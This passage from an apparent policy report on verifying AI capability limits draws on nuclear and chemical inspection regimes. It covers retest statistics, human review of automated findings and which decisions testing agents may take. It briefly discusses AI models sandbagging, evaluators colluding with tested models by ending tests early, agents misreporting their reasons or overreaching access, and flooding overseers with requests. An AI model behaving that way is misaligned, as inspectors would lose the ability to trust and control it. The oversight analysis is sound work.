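The 0.84 in the formula corresponds to the 80 per cent chance. Halving the tolerance requires four times as many tasks.

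The formulas also assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks are really 40 tasks in five versions each, and a model that solves one version nearly always solves the other four, the test provides little more information than 40 tasks would. The standard error then rises from 5 points to about 11. An inspectorate that generates tasks automatically could easily make the mistake of counting such versions as independent tasks.

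### Running identical tasks

The parties can learn much more from the same number of runs if both use the same 200 tasks. They can then look only at the tasks on which their results differed. In both columns below, the state scores 42 per cent and the inspectorate 50.

| Outcome | Results unrelated | Results closely related |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both tests | 42 tasks | 80 tasks |
| Solved only in the state's test | 42 tasks | 4 tasks |
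| Solved only in the inspectorate's test | 58 tasks | 20 tasks |
| Solved in neither | 58 tasks | 96 tasks |
| Size of the gap in standard errors | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The last row is the net difference of 16 tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks with different results. In the left-hand column that is 16 ÷ √100, or 1.6, the same as without pairing. In the right-hand column it is 16 ÷ √24, or 3.3, which is well beyond what chance would normally produce.

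With a fixed tolerance of 10 points, both cases would have been dismissed. For identical tasks, the agreement should therefore set the tolerance in standard errors rather than percentage points. Pairing also reduces the number of log pairs the reviewers have to read, from 200 to 24 in the second case, though it does not show which party is right.

Pairing helps most when the model's result on each task is stable, but results in the 2025 joint exercise often weren't. Each party should therefore run every task several times and compare the averages.

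### Deciding whether a model is under the limit

The parties might agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether it complies. Suppose an agreement bans models that can solve more than 50 per cent of a class of tasks. If any score below 50 per cent counted as a pass, a model with a true success rate of 53 per cent would pass a 200-task test about 18 per cent of the time.

A stricter rule uses the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound, which is roughly the highest true rate that fits the score:

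score + 1.645 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

A model that scores 44 per cent on 200 tasks has an upper bound of 49.8 per cent and passes, while one that scores 45 per cent has an upper bound of 50.8 per cent and is retested. The same calculation in the other direction gives a lower bound, and a model breaches the limit if its lower bound is above 50 per cent. On 200 tasks, a model therefore passes with 88 successes or fewer, is retested with 89 to 111, and breaches the limit with 112 or more.

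| True success rate | Pass | Retest | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 89% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 45% | 42% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 55% | 0.1% | 58% | 42% |
| 60% | Almost 0% | 11% | 89% |

Under this rule, a model at 45 per cent complies but will probably face a retest. The same model would pass about 88 per cent of the time on a test of 800 tasks, so a state with a model near the limit has a reason to accept a longer test.

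The parties could instead presume compliance and act only when the lower bound is above the limit. A model with a true rate of 55 per cent would then pass more often than not. For skills that could help someone build a weapon, it seems better to count uncertain results against the inspected state.

These percentages cover only chance, not the effect of the harness, which in Astra's case was several times larger than the whole retest band. Baker and colleagues also point out that verifying a score against a technical limit does not show that the limit addresses the danger that worried governments.

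### The nuclear inspectors' target values

The IAEA regularly compares a state's declarations with data from its own inspections to detect possible losses or diversion, as *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes. To do this, the agency needs to know how much two honest measurements can differ.

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the uncertainty that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve under normal working conditions. The target is 0.03 per cent for an electronic balance that weighs up to 20 kilograms, and 11.2 per cent for plutonium in a waste drum, which inspectors measure by counting neutrons. Two drum counters could easily differ by 20 per cent through ordinary error, but if two balances differed by 1 per cent, the difference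 would need an explanation.

Each target value has a random and a systematic part. Random error changes from one measurement to the next and shrinks when inspectors average many of them. Systematic error, such as a badly calibrated instrument, pushes a whole series of measurements in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. The drum counter's 11.2 per cent combines 10 per cent of random error with 5 per cent of systematic error:

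√(10² + 5²) = 11.2

The same distinction applies to AI tests. The formulas for 200 tasks describe random error, which the parties can reduce by running more tasks. A harness that discards the model's reasoning causes a systematic error, which would remain even with 20,000 tasks.

The target values come mainly from a database that the IAEA has kept for more than 30 years, which pairs inspectors' measurements with the values that states declared. IAEA analysts estimate the errors from these pairs, and outside experts review the estimates. Where there are too few pairs, the experts can supply a "prospective" value based on technical knowledge until there is enough data. China, Russia and the United States all supported the latest revision, which shows that rival powers can agree on how accurate a measurement should be.

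The target values are not legal requirements. *Applicability of International and DOE Target Values to ALD Destructive Measurement Applications*, a study from the American nuclear site Savannah River, treats them as a benchmark that a method may sometimes acceptably miss. An AI agreement would need firmer rules if missing a tolerance led to a retest, but it could build up its tolerance figures in the same way. Each state would run the agreed tasks on its own model and seal its score before the inspectorate began testing, so every inspection would produce a pair of scores. For the first few years, the inspectorate could use prospective values, obtained by having several teams test the same open-weight model.

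A record of pairs would also help the inspectorate detect a state that slightly misreported its results. Suppose a state's scores were on average 8 points below the inspectorate's over ten inspections, and each gap had a standard error of 5 points. Most of the individual gaps would be within the tolerance. But the average gap would have a standard error of only 1.6 points, so it would be about five standard errors from zero. That would be strong evidence of a consistent cause, though the cause could still be an innocent difference in harnesses.

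The IAEA has revised its values about once every ten years, and its experts have now proposed a continuous review. Tolerances for AI would go out of date much sooner, because they depend on the models and harnesses in use at the time.

### Split samples and graded laboratories

Chemical-weapons inspectors guard against errors by using more than one laboratory. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, inspectors split a sample on site. If it needs off-site analysis, at least two independent accredited laboratories receive it.

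The laboratories do not know which material comes from the inspection. Each gets three unmarked containers holding the real sample, a control and a blank, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a document from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. In chemical analysis, a control normally contains a known substance and a blank contains none of the substances in question. If a laboratory fails to detect the substance in the control, its testing is not sensitive enough. A laboratory that reports finding something in the blank has contaminated its equipment or raised a false alarm.

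Laboratories also have to earn their place. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions for designation, which is the right to analyse real samples:

- The laboratory has a quality system that an internationally recognised body has accredited.
- It has taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, in which it analyses samples that the OPCW has arranged.
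- Its last three grades are three As, or two As and a B.

A designated laboratory normally has to take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and either way it receives no real samples until it regains its status. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States, and four of the 29 were suspended. The OPCW publishes the grades, and laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania received a C or D in 2024 or 2025. But it does not reveal which laboratories work on a particular case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

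A model is easier to copy than a chemical sample is to split, but the copies could not go to several foreign laboratories, so the testers would have to take turns in the sealed room.

The inspectorate could imitate the unmarked containers by putting three models behind identical interfaces: the declared model, a reference model that has the skill being tested, and a reference model that lacks it. If a testing agent failed to find the skill in the reference model that has it, the inspectorate could not rely on that agent to clear the declared model. The disguise would be imperfect, because a testing agent might recognise a model by its style. Earlier models from the same developer would make the best references, provided the inspectorate already had reliable results for them.

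Proficiency tests for AI testers would also need a known right answer, and this is where the analogy with chemistry is weakest. Chemists can prepare a sample containing an exact amount of a substance, but nobody can give a model an exact amount of a dangerous skill. Models with planted behaviours are the nearest substitute. The pass mark would need care, since even specialists have done badly at detecting sandbagging. Grades as strict as the OPCW's could leave the inspectorate with no qualified testers for the hardest questions. It might have to designate a tester for one kind of test, such as hacking, but not another.

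### A retest procedure

These practices suggest a procedure that starts with the cheapest checks and stops as soon as one of them explains the gap.

1. The parties check the logs. They compare the hashes of the model, harness and tasks, list every task with different results and read those logs. Both sets of logs are then marked under both scoring rules, by judges who do not know which party produced them. This can reveal a changed model, a faulty task or a scoring dispute.
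2. Each party reruns its own test on a fresh copy of the declared model, with the same tasks and a fixed number of attempts at each. If chance caused the gap, it should shrink.
3. The parties swap harnesses. If both get about 42 per cent with the state's harness and about 50 with the inspectorate's, the harness explains the gap. If each party keeps its old score whichever harness it uses, the cause is something else, such as the machines, an unrecorded setting or dishonesty.
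4. A third tester repeats the work. The inspectorate draws it by lot from the designated testers that have no tie to either side, and gives it the declared model, the control and the blank without labels.
5. If the gap remains, the case goes to the agreement's governing body with the results of every step. The member states can decide what to do about an unexplained gap, but they should not be able to vote on what the score was.

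The third step needs an exception for cases where two harnesses give different scores and both follow the rules. The parties then know why the scores differ, but not which one to use. For a limit on dangerous skills, the higher score should count.

The procedure can only eliminate innocent explanations, not prove bad faith, and a state can obstruct it at every step by withholding logs or closing the room. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that the parties could presume a refusal to be a sign of a real breach, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The agreement would have to distinguish refusal from genuine problems such as a power failure, perhaps by allowing one postponement with a fixed new date.

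### Stopping the abuse of retests

An inspected state could keep asking for retests until it got a score it liked. A model exactly at the 50 per cent limit has about a 5 per cent chance of passing one test. If a single pass were enough, its chance of passing would rise to 23 per cent with five tests and 40 per cent with ten.

The remedy is to allow one retest and count all the results together. For example, a model that scores 45 per cent on the first 200 tasks and 43 per cent on another 200 has a combined score of 44 per cent. The upper bound for 400 tasks is then 48.1 per cent, so the model passes. A model still gets two chances, which raises the probability that one exactly at the limit wrongly passes from 5 to about 8 per cent. The parties could bring this probability back to 5 per cent by using 1.88 instead of 1.645 in the formula. A model would then need to score 43 per cent or less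 on the first 200 tasks to pass without a retest.

Retests also reveal the test questions, because a state that has read the disputed logs could train its model on the tasks in them. The inspectorate should therefore check the model's hash again before the rerun. It should use the old tasks to explain why the results differed and new ones from a sealed pool to decide whether the model complies.

Delay may be the most tempting abuse, because a few months can matter a great deal in AI. Every step should have a deadline. Until the dispute is over, the state should not be allowed to deploy the model more widely than on the day the dispute began, so that it has less to gain from prolonging the argument.

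Other member states can abuse the procedure too. A rival could challenge every pass to slow a competitor down or to get its experts into the testing room more often. A yearly limit on challenges would help, as would a rule that the neutral testers run any retest and the challenger receives the finding but none of the logs.

An inspected state will never challenge a result that wrongly clears it, so the inspectorate should also retest a random sample of passes every year. If it retested one pass in five, a state with four dangerous models that had wrongly passed would face a 59 per cent chance of having at least one of them retested.

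## Reviewing automated output: the record of nuclear-test monitoring

An inspectorate that used testing agents would receive far more results than its staff could produce themselves, and people would have to check those results before anyone relied on them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which monitors the world for nuclear explosions, has worked this way since 1999. Its software drafts a list of events every day, and its analysts correct the list. Its staff have published figures on how often the software is wrong and how much work the corrections take.

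The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. But 187 states have signed, and the monitoring already runs provisionally. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the network had 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, of a planned 321.

### From signals to a reviewed bulletin

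Most of the stations record ground movements, or sound in the oceans and atmosphere. Software at the organisation's International Data Centre picks out the signals in each station's recording. It then works out which signals from different stations came from the same event, such as an earthquake, a mine blast or a nuclear test. Matching the signals is hard because more than 100 earthquakes occur on a typical day and their signals overlap.

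CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes three lists that software produces before anyone checks the results. The software completes the first within an hour and uses it to request recordings from additional stations. The second, after four hours, includes those recordings and the slower signals that travel through the air. The third, after six hours, adds data that arrived late.

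Analysts then examine every event on the third list. They discard false events, add signals that the software left out and correct the locations. They also fix cases where the software merged two events into one or listed one event twice, and look for events it missed. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues describe two further steps in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*: a review of each event's accuracy and a final quality check. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

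Official pages differ on the timings. CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*, dated April 2008, gives two, six and twelve hours for the automatic lists and four to six days for the bulletin. Qorbani and colleagues give a current target of ten days for the bulletin, falling to two once the treaty is in force. A diagram in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, shows 48 hours, presumably the future deadline. The automatic lists seem to have become faster since 2008, while the human review is now allowed more time than it used to take. Ten days is only a target, so the review may not have slowed down, but the workload figures would explain it if it has.

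After the review, software screens out events with clearly natural features, such as great depth. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect 65 to 70 per cent of the events in the bulletin to remain (*Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*). Remaining in the bulletin does not make an event a suspected nuclear test, because the software keeps every event it cannot rule out. Member states, not the data centre, decide what an event was.

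### Why the totals do not give an acceptance rate

From June 1999 to May 2023, the final automatic list contained about 1.27 million events, the analysts' list 945,000 and the reviewed bulletin 760,000. The analysts' list includes events that the software never proposed, so dividing 945,000 by 1.27 million, which gives 74 per cent, does not give the share of the software's proposals that analysts accepted.

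A better estimate, from *The Iterative Processing Framework* by Tibi, Encarnacao and colleagues (mainly at the Sandia laboratory), is that analysts rejected about 43 per cent of automatic events as false each year. Applying that rate to the whole period gives a rough account of what happened to the events.

| Stage | Events | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Final automatic list | 1,270,000 | Reported |
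| Rejected as false | about 546,000 | 43% of the automatic list |
| Accepted, often after correction | about 724,000 | The remainder |
| Added by analysts | about 221,000 | The number needed to reach the next total |
| Analysts' list | 945,000 | Reported |
| Left out of the bulletin | 185,000 | The difference between the two lists |
| Reviewed bulletin | 760,000 | Reported |

On this estimate, analysts accepted 57 per cent of the automatic events, and their additions made up 23 per cent of their own list. Tibi and colleagues report that this share rose from about 10 per cent in 2001 to about 30 per cent in 2017, so an average of 23 per cent is plausible. The calculation leaves out events that analysts split or merged, and it assumes the rejection rate stayed constant.

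The 185,000 events in the second-to-last row are not mistakes. An event enters the bulletin only if at least three of the network's primary stations recorded it and the evidence is strong enough on a fixed scale. In *Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products*, Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2025) found that the gap between the analysts' list and the bulletin grew from 4 per cent in 2002 to 25 per cent in recent years, mostly because events failed the three-station rule. Anyone who judged the software's accuracy by the bulletin's totals would therefore have wrongly concluded that the software was getting worse.

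Analysts also rarely accept an automatic event unchanged. *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations* (Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues, 2025) reports the corrections analysts made in 2023 to the individual signals behind the automatic events. They changed the arrival time of 42 per cent of the signals and the wave type assigned to 33 per cent. They removed 14 per cent from the events to which the software had attached them.

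### What analysts add, and what it costs

Analysts find many of the missing events by scanning, which means searching the recordings for events after working through the automatic list. Ali and Alamneh report in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* that scanning added 17 to 21 per cent of events, most of them below magnitude 4. That share is lower than Sandia's 30 per cent, but the two figures may measure different things, since analysts also add events during their first pass through the list.

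Even the corrected list is far from complete. For two weeks in May 2010, an expert analyst compiled as full a list as possible and found 11,378 events. Tibi and colleagues calculate that the corrected list missed 9,802 of them, though it contained no false ones. Most of the missing events were presumably too small to matter to the treaty, and reviewing them all would take several times as many people.

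The unit already has too few analysts. Qorbani and colleagues estimate that at least 20 per cent of the work exceeds the analysts' capacity, and the unit often brings in two outside helpers to get the bulletin out on time. The number of events has grown much faster than the number of analysts. The member states have also adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no nominal growth.

Nikolova and Spiliopoulos attribute the rise in events for review mainly to two technical improvements: better processing of sound in the atmosphere and a new program called NET-VISA. An inspectorate should expect a similar increase, because agents that search more thoroughly will flag more behaviour for people to review.

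### Replacing the software

The history of NET-VISA is the best available record of how an international body brings machine learning into its verification work. The older program, Global Association, dates from the 1990s. It divides the Earth into a grid, tries combinations of signals at each point and resolves overlaps with rules that specialists must tune by hand. NET-VISA looks for the set of events that most probably explains all the signals, including those that are only noise. It drops a possible event if the signals would be more probable without it.

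To do this, NET-VISA needs priors, which are expectations such as how accurately each station times a signal and where earthquakes usually occur. It learns most of them from lists that analysts have already corrected.

Researchers presented the idea on a poster at a conference on the treaty in 2009. Analysts then examined a trial list covering 27 hours and found that the program missed fewer events than the older one. A much larger offline test reprocessed all of 2013. The testers compared the results with an independent catalogue of events whose positions are known to within five kilometres. NET-VISA, the older program and the analysts all found 93 of these events. NET-VISA alone found another 93, and the analysts alone found eight.

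Testers usually score such software against the analysts' list. Here, that method would have counted 93 real events as false alarms because only NET-VISA found them.

In the next trials, two analysts checked 116 events that the program suggested from three days their colleagues had already finished reviewing. They confirmed 42 as real, but only six met the criteria for the bulletin. The new program had found events that both the old software and people had missed, though the analysts also had to dismiss 74 false suggestions.

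In July 2017 NET-VISA began running alongside the older program on live data, with two analysts using it experimentally. From January 2018 all analysts saw its extra suggestions after they had finished the standard list. Over the 13 months from July 2018, the NET-VISA list contained 86 per cent of the events in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 70 per cent for the older program. In the NET-VISA list, 53 per cent of entries had no match in the bulletin, compared with 56 per cent in the older program's list. NET-VISA thus missed far fewer events without a higher rate of false alarms. These figures are less independent than those from the 2013 catalogue, because the analysts had built the bulletin from the two lists.

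Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared 1,200 days after the change with two earlier periods of the same length. The analysts' list grew by 4.6 per cent, or about seven events a day, and the number of events found by scanning rose by 17.9 per cent. They recommended that the two programs swap roles, so that analysts would start from NET-VISA's list.

Some people worried that a program that had learned where earthquakes occur would overlook an explosion in a region with few of them. Its designers had given every location some probability. When North Korea conducted its third nuclear test in 2013, the unusual location took 12.7 points off an event score of more than 800, which made almost no difference. A similar deduction would matter more for a weak signal, because its score would be lower.

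The other concern was that the program relearned its priors every week. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that experts feared an error in training could disrupt daily operations. The engineers therefore trained a version on about ten years of data. In an eight-week test, this version found 78 per cent of the analysts' events, up from 77 per cent. The main benefit is that the program behaves the same way from week to week.

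*Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of the complete system under conditions like those in daily operations, with a human analyst judging its performance. In 2025 specialists from the member states heard six presentations on the proposed switch and recommended it. Working Group B, the member states' committee on verification, then approved NET-VISA with the ten-year priors as the analysts' new starting point, 16 years after the poster.

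### The 2024 experiment

The data centre also tests its analysts. *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* (Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise the centre ran in September 2024. Several weeks after the analysts had finished their bulletin, an experienced team independently produced its own list of events to compare with it. The comparison covered three days.

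| Measure | Target | Magnitude 4.0 and above | Magnitude 3.5 and above | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline events also in the bulletin | at least 98% | 61 of 63 (96.8%) | 156 of 169 (92.3%) | 215 of 238 (90.3%) |
| Bulletin events not in the baseline | at most 4% | 1 of 62 (1.6%) | 16 of 172 (9.3%) | 36 of 251 (14.3%) |
| Matched events with overlapping location estimates | at least 96% | 59 of 61 (96.7%) | 144 of 156 (92.3%) | 193 of 215 (89.8%) |

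The bulletin met two of the three targets for events of magnitude 4.0 and above, and none for the larger groups. Saragiotis and colleagues consider either 3.5 or 4.0 a reasonable cut-off and argue that comparisons of very small events mean little. In hard rock, and without any attempt at concealment, magnitude 4.0 corresponds to an explosion of 0.25 to 0.4 kilotons, which is very small for a nuclear weapon. (For all events, they give the proportion missing from the baseline as 16.7 per cent, but that figure divides the 36 events by the number of matches instead of the size of the bulletin.)

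The one failure at magnitude 4.0 is weak evidence of a problem. The analysts missed two of 63 events, and with one miss they would have reached 98.4 per cent. A team with a true rate of 98 per cent would miss two or more about 36 per cent of the time. The 13 misses at magnitude 3.5 and above are too many to explain by chance in this way. An event that appears only in the bulletin may be real, because the baseline team could have missed it.

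A parallel test covered the stations that filter radioactive particles from the air. National data centres in several countries analysed the same samples as the international centre. The organisers counted a radioactive substance as present if at least half of the national reports listed it. Stasic and Laban report in *Results of the Automated and Interactive Radionuclide Reports comparison* that the international centre's automatic reports identified 38 per cent of the relevant substances and its reviewed reports identified 100 per cent.

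Both sets of reports made 13 correct identifications, so the apparent improvement from human review came from a change in the answer key. The key contained 34 substances from the national centres' automatic reports in the first comparison, but only 13 from their reviewed reports in the second. Most of the 21 apparent misses were therefore probably false alarms in the national software, or substances that dropped out because fewer centres sent reviewed reports.

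The false-alarm rate of the reviewed reports also needs careful interpretation. It was 0.4 per cent, well within the 2 per cent target, because the organisers divided 62 false alarms by more than 17,000 possible combinations of sample and substance. But the reports named only 75 relevant substances in total, so 83 per cent of those had no support in the answer key. Stasic and Laban say such comparisons are very uncertain because the right answers are not known. They would prefer artificial samples whose contents the organisers know.

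### Lessons for reviewing model tests

An inspectorate's error rate would also depend on the denominator used. If an agent checked each of 1,000 transcripts for 80 kinds of dangerous behaviour and raised 300 false alarms, it would have raised a false alarm in under 0.4 per cent of its 80,000 checks. If it also raised 20 correct alarms, 94 per cent of all its alarms would be false, and this is the figure the inspected state would care about.

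A single acceptance rate would be equally misleading, so the inspectorate should keep separate counts of:

- findings that reviewers rejected
- findings that they kept but corrected
- findings that they added
- genuine findings that the agreement's rules left out of the report.

The third count requires reviewers to search material that the agents did not flag. Suppose agents read 10,000 transcripts and flag 600. If people check only those 600, they can remove false alarms but won't find dangerous behaviour that the agents missed. If they also read 300 of the other 9,400, chosen at random, and find three with dangerous behaviour, the agents probably missed about 94 such transcripts, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 270.

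The correction rate can also indicate whether reviewers are checking the software's output. Analysts in Vienna change a large share of it, which suggests that they are. In the study of shopping assistants by Park and colleagues, auditors often accepted the agents' verdicts with few changes. If an inspectorate's correction rate fell towards zero, its agents might have improved or its reviewers might have stopped checking. The inspectorate could find out which by planting known errors among the agents' findings and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

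The parties also have to agree how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Shashkin and colleagues use a measure that gives a missed event about ten times the weight of a false one. The weight can decide which tool wins:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviours missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 150 | 20 |
| Penalty if a miss counts 10 times as much | 250 | 220 |
| Penalty if a miss counts 20 times as much | 350 | 420 |

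Agent B does better at the lower weight, and Agent A does better at the higher one. An inspected state would usually want a low weight and its rivals a high one, so they should agree on the weight before anyone compares agents.

NET-VISA's adoption offers a sensible order for introducing a new tool: tests on old data, a trial with a few reviewers, a period beside the existing tool, and then approval by the member states' own experts. Its pace is less suitable, because sixteen years would cover at least eight of the capability cycles in the Uppsala estimate. An inspectorate could speed up some of the work, since a new judge model can mark thousands of recorded transcripts in a day. Trials of a new testing agent would take longer because it needs live models to question. The decision to give up weekly learning is also relevant, because an evaluator model that learned from every inspection would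 have new weights each time, and both sides would have to approve it again.

The reviewers' own tools need investment too. *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data* (Arnal, Zachar and colleagues) describes a programme to replace the data centre's ageing software that began about ten years ago. The new software for analysts will be in development until 2028. If an inspectorate spent its whole budget on agents, its staff could be left without a good way to read the agents' output.

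### Where the comparison breaks down

The data centre's staff get daily practice from earthquakes. The analysts' list for 2000 to 2024 contains just over a million events, or about 112 a day, so the staff can measure an error rate within weeks. An AI inspectorate might test a few dozen models a year, and only a handful might have a dangerous skill, so it would have to practise on stand-ins, such as models with planted behaviours.

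An earthquake also produces the same signals whichever program processes them, so a method that worked on last year's recordings will probably work on next year's. But a target model and its developer can both adapt to the test, so an agent's good record on earlier models is much weaker evidence that it will work on the next one.

A state could try to adapt to nuclear-test monitoring by muffling an explosion or hiding it among earthquakes, but the monitoring system has little experience of this. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests since 2006, all of which it announced, and the older software detected every one. This is a good result from a very small sample, but the six tests do not show how the system would cope with a serious attempt at concealment. The large numbers in the record measure how well software and analysts handle earthquakes.

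The evidence also differs in how independent it is. An event in the bulletin rests on recordings from at least three primary stations, often in different countries, and a fault in one station will not usually appear in the others. A hundred runs of the same testing agent can all share the same fault, much like a hundred readings from a single station.

Finally, CTBTO's member states can request all the raw data and analyse it themselves, as several national centres did in the 2024 experiment. If the logs of an AI inspection had to stay in the sealed room, an inspectorate could repeat that experiment only by bringing in a second team after the first had left, giving it the same logs but not the first team's findings, and comparing what the two teams found.

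## What human inspectors must decide and answer for

The analysts in Vienna correct a list of events, and governments then decide what each event was. An AI inspectorate would have to go further and judge whether a model breaches the agreement. Testing agents could prepare most of the decisions that lead to that finding. Whether agents should also make those decisions depends on more than their skill, because somebody has to justify an accusation to the state concerned and deal with the consequences if it is wrong.

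AI developers already face a version of this choice. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide what the companies hand to AI agents into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They conclude from the companies' own publications that agents now write most of the research code and do most of the first-pass review, while people still set the general direction and decide whether to release a model.

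### Which decisions an agent can take

An agent can usually make a decision alone if the decision is easy to undo and stays within what the inspected state has agreed to.

| Decision | What the agent may do alone | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Propose tests of the agreed skills | Which skills, systems and data the inspection covers, with the inspected state's consent |
| Start | Run the checks that come before a test | Every start and restart |
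| Stop | Pause the test at an agreed warning sign | Whether to end the test for good |
| Removal of safeguards | Nothing | Each removal, for a named test and a fixed period |
| Unplanned lines of testing | Follow a lead with approved tools on approved machines | Any new tool, machine or kind of data |
| Anomalies | List possible causes and run checks to separate them | Which cause the evidence supports |
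| The finding | Assemble the evidence on both sides | The finding itself |

An agent may pause a test but not restart it, because an unnecessary pause wastes only a few hours, whereas failing to stop in time can do serious harm, as the containment failures of 2026 showed. Only a human may end a test, because an evaluator model that was lenient towards the model it was testing could otherwise protect it by finishing early.

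Removing a safeguard makes every later mistake more dangerous. An agent rewarded for finding dangerous skills would also have a reason to request the removal every time.

Unplanned testing is harder to regulate, since it is much of the reason for using agents. Suppose an agent is testing a model's hacking skill and finds a file that mentions a second, undeclared model. It could search the rest of the test machine for that model's name without asking anyone. It should not connect to a server named in the file, because the state never agreed to that and could use the overreach to reject all the results. The inspector on duty would have to raise the matter with the state's representatives.

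Anomalies can also lead to an accusation. If a model's success rate drops from 60 to 20 per cent halfway through a test, the cause may be technical, or the model may have started to underperform deliberately. An agent can help narrow down the cause by rerunning the earlier tasks on a fresh copy of the model. A person should judge the results, because deliberate underperformance implies bad faith by the model or its developer.

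A human inspector should always make the finding and answer for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reasons that did not drive their actions. People also misjudge their own reasons, but an accused state can question an inspector, and the inspectorate can dismiss one who lied.

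Inspectors can give these approvals properly only if they receive few requests. If 30 agents each asked for permission every ten minutes, the inspector on duty would receive 180 requests an hour and have 20 seconds for each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models human attention as a limited resource that every request uses up. In this model, asking more often improves oversight at first and then makes it worse, so an attacker can weaken oversight by flooding the reviewer with requests. Nobody has yet tested the model on people. Still, it would be sensible for inspectors to approve whole classes of action before the test and be interrupted only for exceptions.

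### How review becomes a formality

A person's approval is no safeguard if that person always agrees or sees only what software has selected. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, after AI models have filtered and summarised them.

Even when people do look, a machine's suggestion can change their judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent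 among very experienced ones. The product was imaginary and made errors unusually often, so these figures are a poor guide to hospital practice, but they show that experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions.

Training also seems to offer only partial protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians averaged 73.3 per cent, and those with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent. Some of this gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than deference to bad advice, because no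 group worked without ChatGPT.

Future army officers followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians of similar age and education. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice and could change their answer. They followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9 per cent for the civilians, but those trials include many in which the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

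Both groups also rejected correct AI advice, in about 45 per cent of all trials. An inspector who did this would dismiss a genuine warning. The rate of deference may be low partly because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) adds that people with a low opinion of AI were more accurate overall, although they also wrongly changed more correct labels.

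Some of the evidence is more encouraging for a professional inspectorate. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found excessive deference and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and those of the other nine that did the same found much weaker evidence of deference. But an inspector may have to judge a model that knows more about biology or hacking than the inspector does, and would then lack the expertise that those participants had.

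A better judge model could make inspectors more likely to defer to it when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People's skills also fade when they stop using them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of colonoscopy clinics that had introduced AI assistance. In procedures done without the AI, doctors' detection rate for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain some of the decline.

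### Blind readings, planted errors and quotas

In a blind second reading, an inspector reads a transcript and records a verdict before seeing the judge model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced people's reliance on AI. The inspector would need the raw log, because a summary written by the testing agent would point towards the agent's conclusion. Blind reading is slow, so inspectors could use it for only a small share of the output.

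Planted errors show how much reviewers miss, but only if the errors are hard enough to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The models easily caught the first errors, which were too basic, and making better ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. To test a reviewer of an inspection log, someone could delete the failed tool call that explains a low score and see whether the reviewer notices that the conclusion no longer follows.

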